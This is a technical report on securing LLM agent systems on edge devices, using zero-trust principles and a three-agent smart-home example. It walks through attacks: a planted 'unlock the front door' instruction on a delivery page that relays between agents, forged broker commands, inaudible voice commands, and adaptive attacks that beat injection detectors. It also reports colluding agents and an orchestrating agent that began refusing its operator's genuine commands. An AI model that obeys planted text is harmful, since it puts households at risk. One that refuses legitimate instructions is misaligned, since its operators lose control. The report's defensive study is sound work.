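# Securing LLM agents and multi-agent systems on edge devices

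## What edge agent systems are and what zero trust asks of them

An edge agent system is a set of programs, each built around a large language model, that run on or near the equipment they operate, such as a phone, home hub, vehicle or factory gateway. Securing such a system means protecting each program and the device it runs on, and controlling what the programs send one another and what they may switch on, open or move. Zero trust, an approach developed in corporate and government networks, applies to both tasks. A zero-trust system checks every request against identity, context and policy, wherever it comes from.

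### Agents and multi-agent systems

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can explain how to switch off a lamp but can't switch it off. An agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools, run in a loop so that it can act as well as answer. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a command to the lamp, that the surrounding program, the agent runtime, lets the model call. On each pass through the loop, the runtime gives the model its instructions, its stored notes and whatever has just happened. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call. The runtime executes any tool call, adds the result to the text and starts the next pass.

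An agent's runtime and its model can run on different machines. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for isolating agents on Arm processors, belongs to a newer group of edge systems that run both on the device. In other systems, the runtime is on the phone or hub and sends each model request to a data centre. People call both kinds "an agent on a phone", but with the second, a cloud provider receives whatever the model reads.

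A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared records, joint decisions or delegated tasks. Research papers tend to define the term more narrowly. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli et al., 2026), a survey of 45 published systems, defines it as several language-model components that cooperate on a task. One of the surveyed systems, for electric vehicles, has separate agents for threat analysis, charge estimation and health anomalies. The wider definition is better for security because agents can harm each other without sharing a task. For example, two agents that read and write the same household calendar can affect each other through its entries.

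### Why agents run at the edge

Edge computing is done on or near the device that senses or acts, rather than in a distant data centre. Designers usually give reducing delay as one reason for it. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that processing data close to its source takes less time and bandwidth than a round trip to the cloud. Privacy is another common reason, since audio from a living room or readings from a hospital bed can stay on the premises. A local system can also keep working when the internet connection drops.

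The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Delay is well measured, though only within individual systems. One project in Moghaddam and colleagues' survey, which ran agent workloads on a small edge cluster, reported 45% lower end-to-end latency than a naive deployment. Many of the surveyed systems keep data local for privacy, but only two of the 45 studies measured a privacy outcome such as leakage or compliance. The evidence for working offline is weaker still. Three studies focused mainly on reachability, memory consistency or migration, and none of them tested whether a system kept working while a vehicle switched networks or the uplink was intermittent.

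Local models are also small. In the same survey, open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters do most of the reasoning on devices such as Jetson boards, smartphones and Raspberry Pis, while larger commercial models in the cloud handle harder tasks.

### Three deployment patterns

*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent systems that control physical devices into three patterns, each with its own attack surface.

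- In a cloud-hosted system the runtime and the model are both in a data centre, which sends commands to the devices. The operator gets one place to enforce rules and keep an audit log. Every sensor reading and command leaves the building.
- In an edge-local system several agents run on local machines and coordinate through a local message server, with no need of the cloud in normal operation. Data stays in, but there is no central point of enforcement, and each machine is something to attack.
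- A hybrid system keeps quick actions local and sends heavy model work to the cloud. Unless the designer partitions it carefully, it inherits the weaknesses of both other patterns.

Mixed designs are the most common. Of the systems that Moghaddam and colleagues surveyed, seven reason and act entirely locally, ten work locally first and escalate selected requests, and sixteen spread roles across several tiers.

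Zhan and colleagues measured the difference in exposure. In a ten-minute session, one local machine handled 50 messages, 200 sensor reads and 30 light commands without sending any traffic to an outside address. Ten calls to a cloud model sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses. The two workloads did not match, and Zhan and colleagues present the comparison only as an indication of the direction of the difference. The local result also covers only device traffic, which matters because of how their system gets its model output.

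### A house with three agents

That system is a home installation in daily use, and it is the example from here on. Its three agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

| Role | Machine | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent ("Rupert"), which hands out work | Mac mini M4, 16 GB of memory; also hosts the message broker | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Phone agent ("Percy") | Moto G35 with Android 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
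| Gateway agent ("Jeeves"), which operates devices | Intel NUC N150, 16 GB of memory, Ubuntu 24.04 | GPT-5.2 |

The devices are five Philips Hue lights, three smart switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. None of them is an agent. The gateway controls them through Home Assistant, a home-automation program.

The agents communicate through a broker, a server that receives messages and forwards them to whoever has subscribed to their topic. It uses MQTT, a lightweight protocol designed for telemetry and common in smart-home equipment. Each message contains a sender's name, a type, a timestamp, an identifier that links it to related messages, and the content. Messages travel over Tailscale, a virtual private network, and the broker has no port open to the public internet. Decisions, commands, status reports and audit records all go through this one broker.

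To turn off a light, the orchestrating agent publishes a command. The gateway then checks the light's current state, switches it off through Home Assistant, and confirms the change. Zhan and colleagues timed this sequence 150 times and found a mean of 116.7 milliseconds from publication to confirmation. This excludes the model's inference time before the command is published.

The paper presents the installation as an edge-local swarm, but by the paper's own definitions it looks more like a hybrid, because it gets model output from cloud providers over the internet. (The paper mentions an unnamed local model on the phone in one experiment.) Results about messages, the broker and the network are therefore safer to apply to fully local systems than results about where data goes.

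Suppose the gateway also controls a lock on the front door. The lock is useful here because wrongly opening a door matters more than wrongly lighting a lamp. Zhan and colleagues switched lights and mention a door lock only to illustrate timing, giving about 500 milliseconds for the bolt to move.

### What the edge makes harder

Defenders of edge devices have fewer resources than defenders of a data centre, especially memory and power. Luo and colleagues list limited computing resources, energy and the cost of communicating with the cloud as the main obstacles to running language models at the edge. Security checks use these same resources. Zhan and colleagues state that edge hardware cannot run a full set of guardrails, meaning the filters and checking models that screen an agent's input and output. They suggest quick checks on the device and slower ones in the cloud for high-stakes actions.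 They did not measure this limit, and it probably varies widely between security controls. For example, *AgenTEE* reports less than 5.15% overhead for running agents under hardware isolation on one Arm platform.

Attackers can also get physical access to edge devices. A phone can be left in a taxi, and a gateway may sit in a hallway or an unlocked cabinet. Zhan and colleagues assume that an attacker may have physical access, and give a stolen phone and a USB debugging cable as examples.

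Connections can also break. When the researchers turned off the phone's WiFi, it took 35.7 seconds to become reachable again over a backup link. Restoring the network took nearly all of that time, since reconnecting to the broker takes under 20 milliseconds. Throughout the outage, nobody could send the phone agent a command, read its audit log or monitor it. The backup was a USB link that developers use, and the researchers expect a switch to a mobile network to be quicker, so the figure is better read as an upper bound for that phone than as a typical outage.

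Finally, some actions cannot be undone. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a copy, but relocking a door does not help if a burglar is already inside. A command takes roughly 117 milliseconds to produce a confirmed effect, which is too fast for a person to intervene. An automatic monitor might be able to if a lock's bolt takes 500 milliseconds to move, because the record of the command could reach the monitor before the bolt finished moving. However, the 117-millisecond figure was measured on a lamp, the 500-millisecond figure is an assumption, and Zhan and colleagues did not build a monitor to test the idea. A solid-state relay switches in under 5 milliseconds, which would leave the monitor no time to intervene.

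### Why a perimeter fails

The traditional way to protect a network is to defend its perimeter. A firewall or private network separates inside from outside, users prove who they are when they enter, and the machines inside largely trust one another. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare this to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, then mingle with staff and crew in the boarding area, where everyone counts as cleared. The paper calls such an area an implicit trust zone.

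The weakness is that an attacker who gets past the checkpoint, or takes over somebody already inside, can move from machine to machine with little to stop them. Security engineers call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues describe it as one of the biggest problems US federal agencies have faced.

In the example house, the private network is the perimeter. It keeps outsiders away from the broker, but it doesn't stop a stolen phone that is already a member or an add-on package that quietly installs its own MQTT client. When Zhan and colleagues published a command from inside the network under another agent's name, the broker accepted it. Encrypting the network made no difference, because the forged message travelled through the encrypted tunnel like any other. Zhan and colleagues also cite the February 2026 breach of about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums as a case where compromised credentials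 gave control of many devices at once.

### The principles of zero trust

Rose and colleagues' document is Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and most later work takes its vocabulary from there. The idea is older. The authors trace it to a US defence programme called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against relying on network boundaries; John Kindervag coined the name "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. The starting assumption is that an attacker is already present on the network. Seven principles follow, given here with the house in mind:

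1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect. That includes the lock and the camera, and also an agent's stored memory.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever it starts. A message from inside the private network must meet the same requirements as one from the internet, including proof of its source.
3. Access covers one session with one resource and carries the least privilege that the task needs. Permission to read a motion sensor gives no permission to open the door.
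4. Policy is dynamic. Besides identity it can weigh the requesting device's software version, the time, the location and past behaviour.
5. The owner monitors the condition of every device and regards none as inherently trustworthy.
6. Authentication (who is asking?) and authorisation (may they do this?) come before access, and the system repeats them as a session goes on.
7. The owner collects information about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

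The paper describes these as an ideal that many organisations will probably meet only in part. It is also written for enterprises, which have staff, an inventory of equipment and a system for issuing digital certificates. A household or small workshop often has none of these, so the product has to include equivalents.

Three components implement these principles. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request and logs the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing credentials and opening or closing the path between requester and resource. The policy enforcement point sits on that path and passes only the traffic the administrator has configured it to allow. Everything behind the enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, which the designer should keep small by placing the enforcement point as close to the resource as possible. If it were at the house's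 internet router, any agent inside the house could open the door unchecked, so it should be directly in front of the lock.

### One request, step by step

Rose and colleagues illustrate the components with a laptop that needs access to a human-resources database. The same sequence applies when the homeowner walks up the path and the agent on her phone sends a request to unlock the front door.

1. The enforcement point in front of the lock receives the request and holds it. Nothing has reached the lock.
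2. It forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine checks that the credential really belongs to the phone agent and that the phone runs approved, up-to-date software. It then looks up the rule, which might allow this agent to unlock this door when the phone is within a few metres and nobody has reported it missing.
4. The engine approves and logs its decision. The administrator issues a short-lived credential for this session and configures the enforcement point to let the command through.
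5. The door unlocks, and the enforcement point closes the path. A request to view the camera a minute later starts again at step 1.

If the engine had refused, the administrator would have signaled the enforcement point to close the connection. The engine and the administrator can be one program, as they are in some commercial products, and in this house that program could run on the Mac mini. NIST's model also allows them to run in the cloud, but then if the internet connection drops, no new decision can reach the door and the homeowner is left outside. Zhan and colleagues' installation would need changes to support any of this. NIST's components exchange their decisions on a channel separate from ordinary data, whereas everything in the house shares one broker.

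The sequence has a gap that matters more for agents than for laptops. Suppose the phone agent reads a web page on which a stranger planted the sentence "unlock the front door", and the model follows it. The credential is genuine, the phone is in good order, and if the homeowner is standing in her hallway, the request satisfies even the distance rule. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper on agents in high-performance computing, argues that checking who is asking, and in what context, is necessary but insufficient, because an attacker can hijack an agent that has authenticated correctly. A stricter rule, such as requiring the owner to confirm on the phone's screen, would help, but it would also reduce some of the convenience for which people install agents.

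### Zero trust reaches edge agents

Researchers began to apply zero trust to systems of several language models at the edge in 2025. In an August survey, *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim to give the first systematic treatment and base a complete design on NIST's publication. The claim holds if read narrowly, because Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had proposed zero trust for large general-purpose models on networked devices that May, in *Zero-Trust Foundation Models*, though they paid more attention to training and deploying models than to agents that send each other messages. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge earlier defences that followed zero-trust principles one at a time, and their survey combines those principles.

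The two surveys disagree about what counts as zero trust. Li and colleagues include trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor that isolate code and data from the rest of a device, among its building blocks. Liu and colleagues classify the same hardware as perimeter security, along with output filters and adversarial training, arguing that each relies on a boundary and on trust in whatever is inside it. The label matters less than whether the rest of the system keeps checking requests from the isolated code. Isolation cannot stop an agent from following a planted instruction, and checking a request is of little use if malware on the phone can steal the credential used to make it.

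A designer therefore has two layers to protect. The model layer is one agent's model, its inputs and outputs, and the device the agent runs on. The coordination layer is everything that connects agents: messages, identities, permissions, delegation, shared records and joint decisions.

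## Separating model failures from coordination failures

A threat model lists what a system has to protect, who might attack it, what each attacker controls, and which safeguard should stop each attack. For an edge agent system, it should also name the layer where each safeguard belongs, because a safeguard in the wrong layer achieves little. For example, a better filter on the gateway's model won't stop forged commands from the broker that look exactly like real ones, and signing messages won't help when an uncompromised phone agent passes on a stranger's instructions. The designer should therefore assign each failure to the layer where a control can stop it, which is sometimes not the layer where it started.

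Both layers need attention because splitting work between agents changes where the risk lies. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that a single agent holds its authority and stored information in one place. An attacker who takes over that agent therefore gets both. Using several agents divides the authority and information among them, but a compromise can then travel through their connections.

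### Threats within one model and between models

Liu and colleagues sort threats to edge systems by whether they arise within one model or between several. The examples are theirs, slightly shortened.

| Where | Threat | Edge example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one model | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and prompt injection (text in the input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction) | A local model with little moderation discloses system secrets |
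| | Unexpected abilities | A local model turns out to be able to bypass authentication |
| | Data leakage | A model reveals access credentials that it has seen |
| | Toxic or misaligned responses | A vehicle's model makes a wrong driving decision |
| Between models | Expanded attack surface | One compromised agent passes malicious prompts to its peers |
| | Over-permissive integration | A model wired directly to equipment issues a command nobody intended |
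| | Insecure communication | An attacker impersonates a trusted agent over a lightweight protocol |
| | Consensus manipulation | A dishonest agent distorts a vehicle fleet's joint decision |
| | Cross-context data leakage | A maintenance agent asks a building agent for context and receives individual people's energy data |

The evidence for the entries varies. For unexpected abilities, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 wrote working exploits for 87% of a set of known software flaws when given their official descriptions. GPT-4 is a large cloud model, so the result is weak evidence of what a small model on a gateway can do.

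The division between model failures and coordination failures works as a checklist, but some threats don't fit neatly into one category. Prompt injection appears under both single models and insecure communication. The main example of over-permissive integration, GPT-4 recruiting a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, involved one model with tools and no other agent.

The list of threats between models also leaves out accidental coordination failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes single-agent failures as given and examines two kinds of failure between agents in systems that one organisation controls. Miscoordination covers misread messages and bad handoffs between cooperating agents, such as when two agents each assume the other has locked the door. Propagation is the spread of an error, a false belief, private data or a malicious instruction from one agent to another.

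A long list of threats doesn't show which failures depend on interaction between agents. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, catalogue 193 threats in nine categories. They generated the candidates with an AI model, told it to explain how each threat differed from the known risks of single models, and had a certified professional review the results. One entry that remained describes an attacker who hijacks keyboard shortcuts on an approval screen, but a house with only one agent and one approval screen would have the same weakness.

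### Removing the interaction

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, gives a sharper test. The tester runs an attack on the full system, then repeats it with the interaction between agents removed. The attacker's input, the definition of success and the protected property, such as "the door opens only when the owner has authorised it", should be the same in both runs.

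Let *q* be the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the stated goal) in the full system, and *q*₀ the rate without the interaction. Yang and colleagues distinguish four cases. This report adds the symbols and the house examples.

| Case | What happens without the interaction | Rates | Example in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure persists much as before | *q* ≈ *q*₀ > 0 | A caller talks the phone agent into revealing the owner's address |
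| Amplified | The failure shrinks: it is rarer, spreads less, fades sooner or does less damage | Often *q* > *q*₀ > 0 | A false note misleads the phone agent and reaches the others through a shared calendar |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | *q* > 0, *q*₀ ≈ 0 | One agent gives out the address and another the holiday dates, which together tell a burglar where and when to come |
| Structurally multi-agent | The comparison loses its meaning | *q*₀ undefined | Two agents secretly coordinate their votes on whether to admit a visitor |

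An attack that succeeds equally often in both runs still counts as amplified if interaction lets it reach more agents or survive a restart. None of the four names fits a failure that interaction makes rarer, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

These results usually show which layer needs fixing. Inherited failures tend to require changes to one agent's model, device or permissions. Composition-induced failures tend to require changes to the coordination layer, since each agent behaves acceptably by itself. For amplified failures, it makes sense to work on both the first agent and the coordination layer, so that the agent is less likely to fail and the damage spreads less far if it does.

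Testing a single agent can't measure structurally multi-agent failures, because one agent cannot collude with itself or rig a quorum and the rate would always be zero. The tester should instead keep all the agents and change the relation under study. To test for collusion in the visitor vote, the tester could close the private channel between two of the voters, leave both voting, and see whether the outcome changes. Even then, agreement doesn't prove collusion. Agents that share a model, a prompt or a source of information may make the same mistake independently, so the tester should vary those too. Of 21 published evaluations that tested for inherited or amplified effects, only six ran a single-agent version for comparison.

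### Which agent is the baseline?

The test is harder to apply when the agents differ in ability. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested commercial coding tools in which a strong agent can hand file-reading to a cheaper one. They planted a forged record among genuine files and counted how often the system adopted its false claim. These are the results for one tool and one type of forgery:

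| Who read the files | False claim adopted |
|---|---|
| Strong agent alone | 1 of 180 |
| Weak agent alone | 22 of 180 |
| Weak agent, reporting to the strong one | 20 of 180 |
| Second strong agent, reporting to the first | 0 of 180 |

Delegation produced twenty times as many failures as the strong agent alone, but almost the same number as the weak agent alone. The same failure can therefore correctly be called amplified or inherited, depending on the baseline. Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. That fits these figures well, but it fits less well with another forgery they tried on the same tool, where the weak agent failed 136 times alone and the pair failed 75 times. The strong agent evidently caught some of the errors in that case.

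A threat model should therefore record which agent served as the baseline, and testing every agent alone is safer. This matters at the edge, where a designer may well have a small local model read incoming text and a larger one decide how to respond. Testing only the larger model would miss failures in the smaller one.

The tester also has to choose what to remove. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, describes an agent that read its own earlier messages in a shared Discord channel, mistook them for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting source code to compare notes. The study classifies this as a failure unique to multi-agent communication. But there was no second copy, so removing the other agents might have changed nothing. Removing the shared channel would have been the more informative test.

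### Where the attacker stands

A threat model also has to say where each attacker starts. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions:

- An outsider controls content or services beyond the system, such as a web page that the phone agent reads.
- A user gives instructions through a normal, authorised interface. In the house this could be a guest talking to the microphone.
- A member controls one or more of the agents, perhaps through a malicious add-on package on the gateway.
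- A controller of shared infrastructure holds something that all the agents depend on, such as the broker, the shared records or the monitoring system.

An attacker's position alone doesn't determine what they can do. One member may only be able to send messages, while another can also change shared records or delegate tasks. Yang and colleagues therefore also ask what the attacker can control, how long the access lasts, and which party and security property the system is meant to protect.

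Edge systems need one more entry, for the attacker who has physical possession of the device. Zhan and colleagues include physical access among their assumptions, but Yang and colleagues do not list it as a separate position. It can give an attacker several of the other positions. A thief with the unlocked phone can act as a user. If she extracts the phone agent's credentials, she becomes a member, and if she takes the Mac mini, she has the broker. She can also disconnect the device and examine it unmonitored for as long as she likes.

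### Following one attack through the house

Many attacks cross several agents, so Yang and colleagues describe them as paths. A path starts at the attacker's position, crosses one or more points where information or authority is transferred, and ends in a violated security property. Their running example is control-flow hijacking, in which outside content enters the system, honest agents relay it, and an agent that can write code or send email acts on it.

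An attack could follow the same path in the house. Suppose the owner asks when a parcel will arrive, the delivery page contains text planted to get the front door opened, and the house is better defended than Zhan and colleagues' installation, with signed messages, verified device software and a policy enforcement point in front of the lock.

| Step | Local check | Why it passes | What the next agent cannot see |
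|---|---|---|---|
| The phone agent opens the delivery page | May this agent browse, and is this the expected site? | Both answers are yes | Which parts of the page a stranger wrote |
| The phone agent sends a summary to the orchestrating agent | Is the signature genuine, and is the phone's software approved? | The phone agent really sent it | That the summary includes a stranger's request |
| The orchestrating agent asks the gateway to open the door for the courier | May it assign this task, and is the task plausible? | Couriers do need doors opened | That the owner asked only for a delivery time |
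| The gateway sends the unlock command | May the gateway operate this lock? | Operating devices is its job | The lock sees only a permitted command |

The door opens even though each check gave the correct result for the condition it tested. No agent lied, and no attacker controlled an agent or stole a credential. The failure occurred because nobody checked whether the permission to open the door came from the owner, who never gave it. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure, in which instructions or authority pass between agents and produce effects outside their original purpose. Detecting it requires tracing the origin of the request and the authority behind it along the whole path.

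In the removal test, the failure disappears without messages between the agents, because the phone agent alone cannot open the door and the gateway alone never reads the web page. But a single agent with both a browser and control of the lock could be misled by the same text. Dividing these two powers was a sensible precaution, although the messages between the agents recombined them.

Defences could interrupt the path at several points. A filter might catch the planted text before the phone agent's model processes it. Messages could carry a label showing that some of their content came from an untrusted page. The enforcement point could refuse to unlock unless the request traces back to the owner, which is one of several defences against misuse of delegated authority. Blocking one step isn't enough if another route stays open. If the phone agent had saved the planted request in the shared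 calendar, the orchestrating agent might act on it a week later, and a filter on web pages wouldn't catch it.

### Does architecture matter more than the model?

Zhan and colleagues claim that, for agents that control physical systems, deployment architecture affects security more than any measure applied to the model or its prompts. If so, a designer with a limited budget should start with where the agents run and how they connect.

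The paper's main argument is that a cloud-hosted agent with excellent guardrails still sends 65 kilobytes of context to outside servers in each planning cycle, whereas a local agent with no guardrails sends nothing out and produces an audit record quickly enough for a monitor to stop many physical actions. But the 65 kilobytes is the total for ten calls, and the figure of zero for the local agent leaves out the agents' own calls to cloud models. More importantly, guardrails aren't meant to reduce network traffic or speed up an audit log.

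The study also gives no basis for ranking the two kinds of defence, because it excluded prompt injection and jailbreaks as separate from the question of architecture. The researchers gave the agents a shared, version-controlled record to keep their views of a task consistent, but they did not evaluate guardrails or any other defences. The study does establish that a more careful model on the gateway would have had no reliable way to recognise the forged command that the broker accepted.

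One observation in the study suggests the opposite. After a series of forged test messages, the orchestrating agent began to refuse genuine commands from its operator, who had to reassure it through a separate messaging app. Zhan and colleagues note that a conventional program would not have decided to distrust its own channel. They conclude that systems like theirs need protection at both the infrastructure and the agent level, which fits poorly with the headline claim.

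A fairer comparison would vary the model and the architecture separately. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 harmful browser tasks in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They use "architecture" to mean how agents divide and share work, while Zhan and colleagues use it mainly to mean where agents run and how they communicate.

GPT-4o working alone completed 10% of the harmful tasks. When an orchestrating agent divided the work among two to four specialists, completion rose to between 27% and 38%, probably because each specialist handled only a harmless-looking click or form entry and none received the whole request. Two weaker-aligned models also completed more harmful tasks with two specialists, with Qwen3-VL rising from 9% to 40% and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every arrangement.

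Architecture could achieve nearly as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o completed only 3% of the harmful tasks when the orchestrating agent reviewed progress after every action of a single executor, and it did as well on legitimate tasks as it did alone. The benefit didn't carry over to harmful coding tasks, where the same arrangement raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 9% to 25%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at zero throughout. On desktop tasks, even strong models became more vulnerable under simple delegation.

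So Zhan and colleagues' general claim goes beyond their evidence. Architecture determines who can read traffic or forge a command, and no guardrail changes that. But in Hagag and colleagues' tests, a well-aligned model protected against harmful requests more dependably than architecture did, because it held up across most arrangements. This is awkward for edge designers, who may have to run a small model locally. The tests covered only malicious users, with no prompt injection, compromised agents or edge hardware, so they don't show how the attack on the front door would have turned out.

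### Assigning each failure to a layer

Yang and colleagues group defences for multi-agent systems into four types. Identity and authority controls determine who may take part and what each agent may do. Interaction controls change who can influence whom and how a group combines its votes. Detection and containment find harmful behaviour and limit its spread. State and provenance controls govern what information agents may share or store, and record its origin. These types deal with interaction, so the table adds defences for single models and devices. Where the table lists both layers, a control in either can stop some attacks but leaves others open.

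| Failure | Layer where a control can stop it | Type of defence |
|---|---|---|
| One agent follows a jailbreak or planted text | Model | Input screening; a better-aligned model |
| One model reveals private data | Model | Less sensitive data in its input and memory; output screening |
| One model gives a wrong or harmful answer | Model; coordination if the answer triggers an action | Output checks; identity and authority |
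| A model has an unexpected ability | Both | Testing before deployment; identity and authority |
| A thief reads or alters a device | Model; coordination once the thief has its credentials | Hardware isolation and software verification; identity and authority (revoking credentials) |
| An agent has more power than its task needs | Coordination | Identity and authority |
| An attacker forges a command | Coordination | Identity and authority |
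| Agents misread a handoff or hold conflicting records | Coordination | State and provenance |
| A compromise spreads from agent to agent | Both | Input screening; interaction; detection and containment |
| Honest agents relay hostile text to a privileged tool | Both | Input screening; identity and authority; state and provenance |
| Harmless disclosures add up to a private fact | Coordination | State and provenance |
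| Agents collude or vote dishonestly | Coordination | Interaction; detection and containment |

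## Protecting a model from hostile input

A jailbreak comes from the person talking to the model, while a prompt injection comes from a third party, such as whoever planted the text on the delivery page. Injection is usually the bigger worry for an agent, because the attacker needs no access to the house and can cause the agent to take an action as well as give a bad answer.

### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

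A language model processes all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the delivery page. The runtime can put markers around each part, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to treat the marked parts differently, but does not guarantee that it will.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Parameterized queries solved that problem by fixing the structure of the query first, so that the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a plain value. This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from values, which ordinary language lacks. "Leave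 the door unlocked for the courier" is an instruction if the owner says it but only information if it appears in a neighbour's note. Narisetty and colleagues also cite measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reliably made models separate instructions from information. They conclude that defences inside the model can reduce successful attacks but can't guarantee that none will succeed.

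### Routes into an edge agent

Text gives attackers the most opportunities. Narisetty and colleagues trust the developer's instructions and, with some reservations, the user's direct input. They treat everything else as untrusted, including web pages, files, tool results, stored notes and messages from other agents.

A microphone makes that rule hard to apply, because it picks up whoever is in the room. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of edge agents that process sound, express the problem as a formula, given here in slightly simpler notation. From a sound in context *c*, the system estimates the speaker *ŝ* and the intended listener *d̂*. A policy *P* then decides whether to allow the requested operation *u*:

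*â* = *P*(*ŝ*, *d̂*, *u*, *c*)

The correct decision *a* uses the true speaker and listener. Security fails when the system allows a command (*â* = 1) that should be forbidden (*a* = 0). A cloned voice makes the estimated speaker *ŝ* wrong, and a television character who says "open the door" can make the estimates of both speaker and listener wrong. If the house's loudspeaker reads a web page aloud, the microphone also picks up whatever a stranger wrote there.

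People can't hear some of these commands. Attackers have sent them to microphones as ultrasound, as vibrations through solid objects and as light, or hidden them in other audio. Success depends heavily on the microphone, the room and the distance, and researchers have rarely tested whether such a command leads an agent to act.

How an agent processes audio affects what a defender can inspect. Some agents convert speech to text before passing it to the language model, so a text filter can check it. Others feed the sound into the model more directly, and Wang and colleagues describe attacks on these agents that never appear in a transcript.

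Cameras create a similar risk, since an agent that reads text in images might follow an instruction on a sign held up to a doorbell camera. Sensor readings can also contain text, such as the device's name, but a false number can do harm without any instruction. Someone who heats a temperature sensor might lead an agent to infer a fire and unlock the doors. An injection filter would not catch this, so comparing the reading with one from a second sensor would help more.

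### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A defence's success rate means little unless we know whether the attacker could adapt to the defence. In a fixed test, researchers run a list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or probes the defence and revises the attack after seeing how each attempt turned out.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports adaptive attacks on twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attacks propose texts, score them and use the best ones to propose better ones. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a contest with over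 500 people. On a subset of scenarios, the contestants together broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some received the defence's own confidence scores. A stranger who edits a delivery page gets much less feedback, perhaps only whether the door opened. But edge products are easy to practise on. An attacker can buy the same hub, copy the filter and model stored on it, and perfect the attack at home before using it.

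### Training against attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and rewards it for resisting them. Liu and colleagues describe a version called ReFAT, which disrupts an internal signal associated with refusing harmful requests, so that the model must learn to refuse without it.

Training on known attacks has generalised poorly to new ones. Only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted instructions, succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96%. They also broke StruQ, which trains a model to keep marked instructions and data apart, in every case they tried, often with text that imitated the developer's instructions. They point out that in image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks.

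Newer commercial models are harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from a public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built a stronger attacker from teams of agents that test injections and share notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to get the model to call a tool unrelated to the user's task. In one, a poisoned reply from a tutoring service makes the model record somebody's vital signs.

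The tests included four versions of Gemini, among other models. Even the most robust models followed some injections from the strongest versions of this attacker, and every model's resistance fell significantly as the attacker became more capable. Gemini ran without its protections outside the model, so a complete product might do better. The target actions were mostly harmless, and a model might refuse more often if the action were obviously dangerous. But unlocking a door is also a routine request, so this test may represent attacks on the house better than one with openly malicious goals.

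Results are worse for models that a designer can download. Kurakin and colleagues found remarkably low resistance in three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, despite their strong scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model small enough for a phone. Averaged across several defences, the highest attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

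### Input classifiers

An input classifier, one kind of guard model, labels text as safe or unsafe before the agent's model processes it. Liu and colleagues cite a layered filter that used GPT-4 for this and detected 97% of various injection attacks. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it doesn't measure performance against an attacker who rewrites whatever the filter catches, and GPT-4 is too large to run on a gateway.

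Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are much smaller and are based on BERT, a compact language model. The attacker could see the detector's verdict and confidence score. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem.

Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks. One said that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. A detector strict enough to block that would also block many genuine notes. In the house, it would have trouble classifying a delivery page that says the courier needs the door open. Classifiers are still worth having against careless attackers because they are easy to add without changing the main model.

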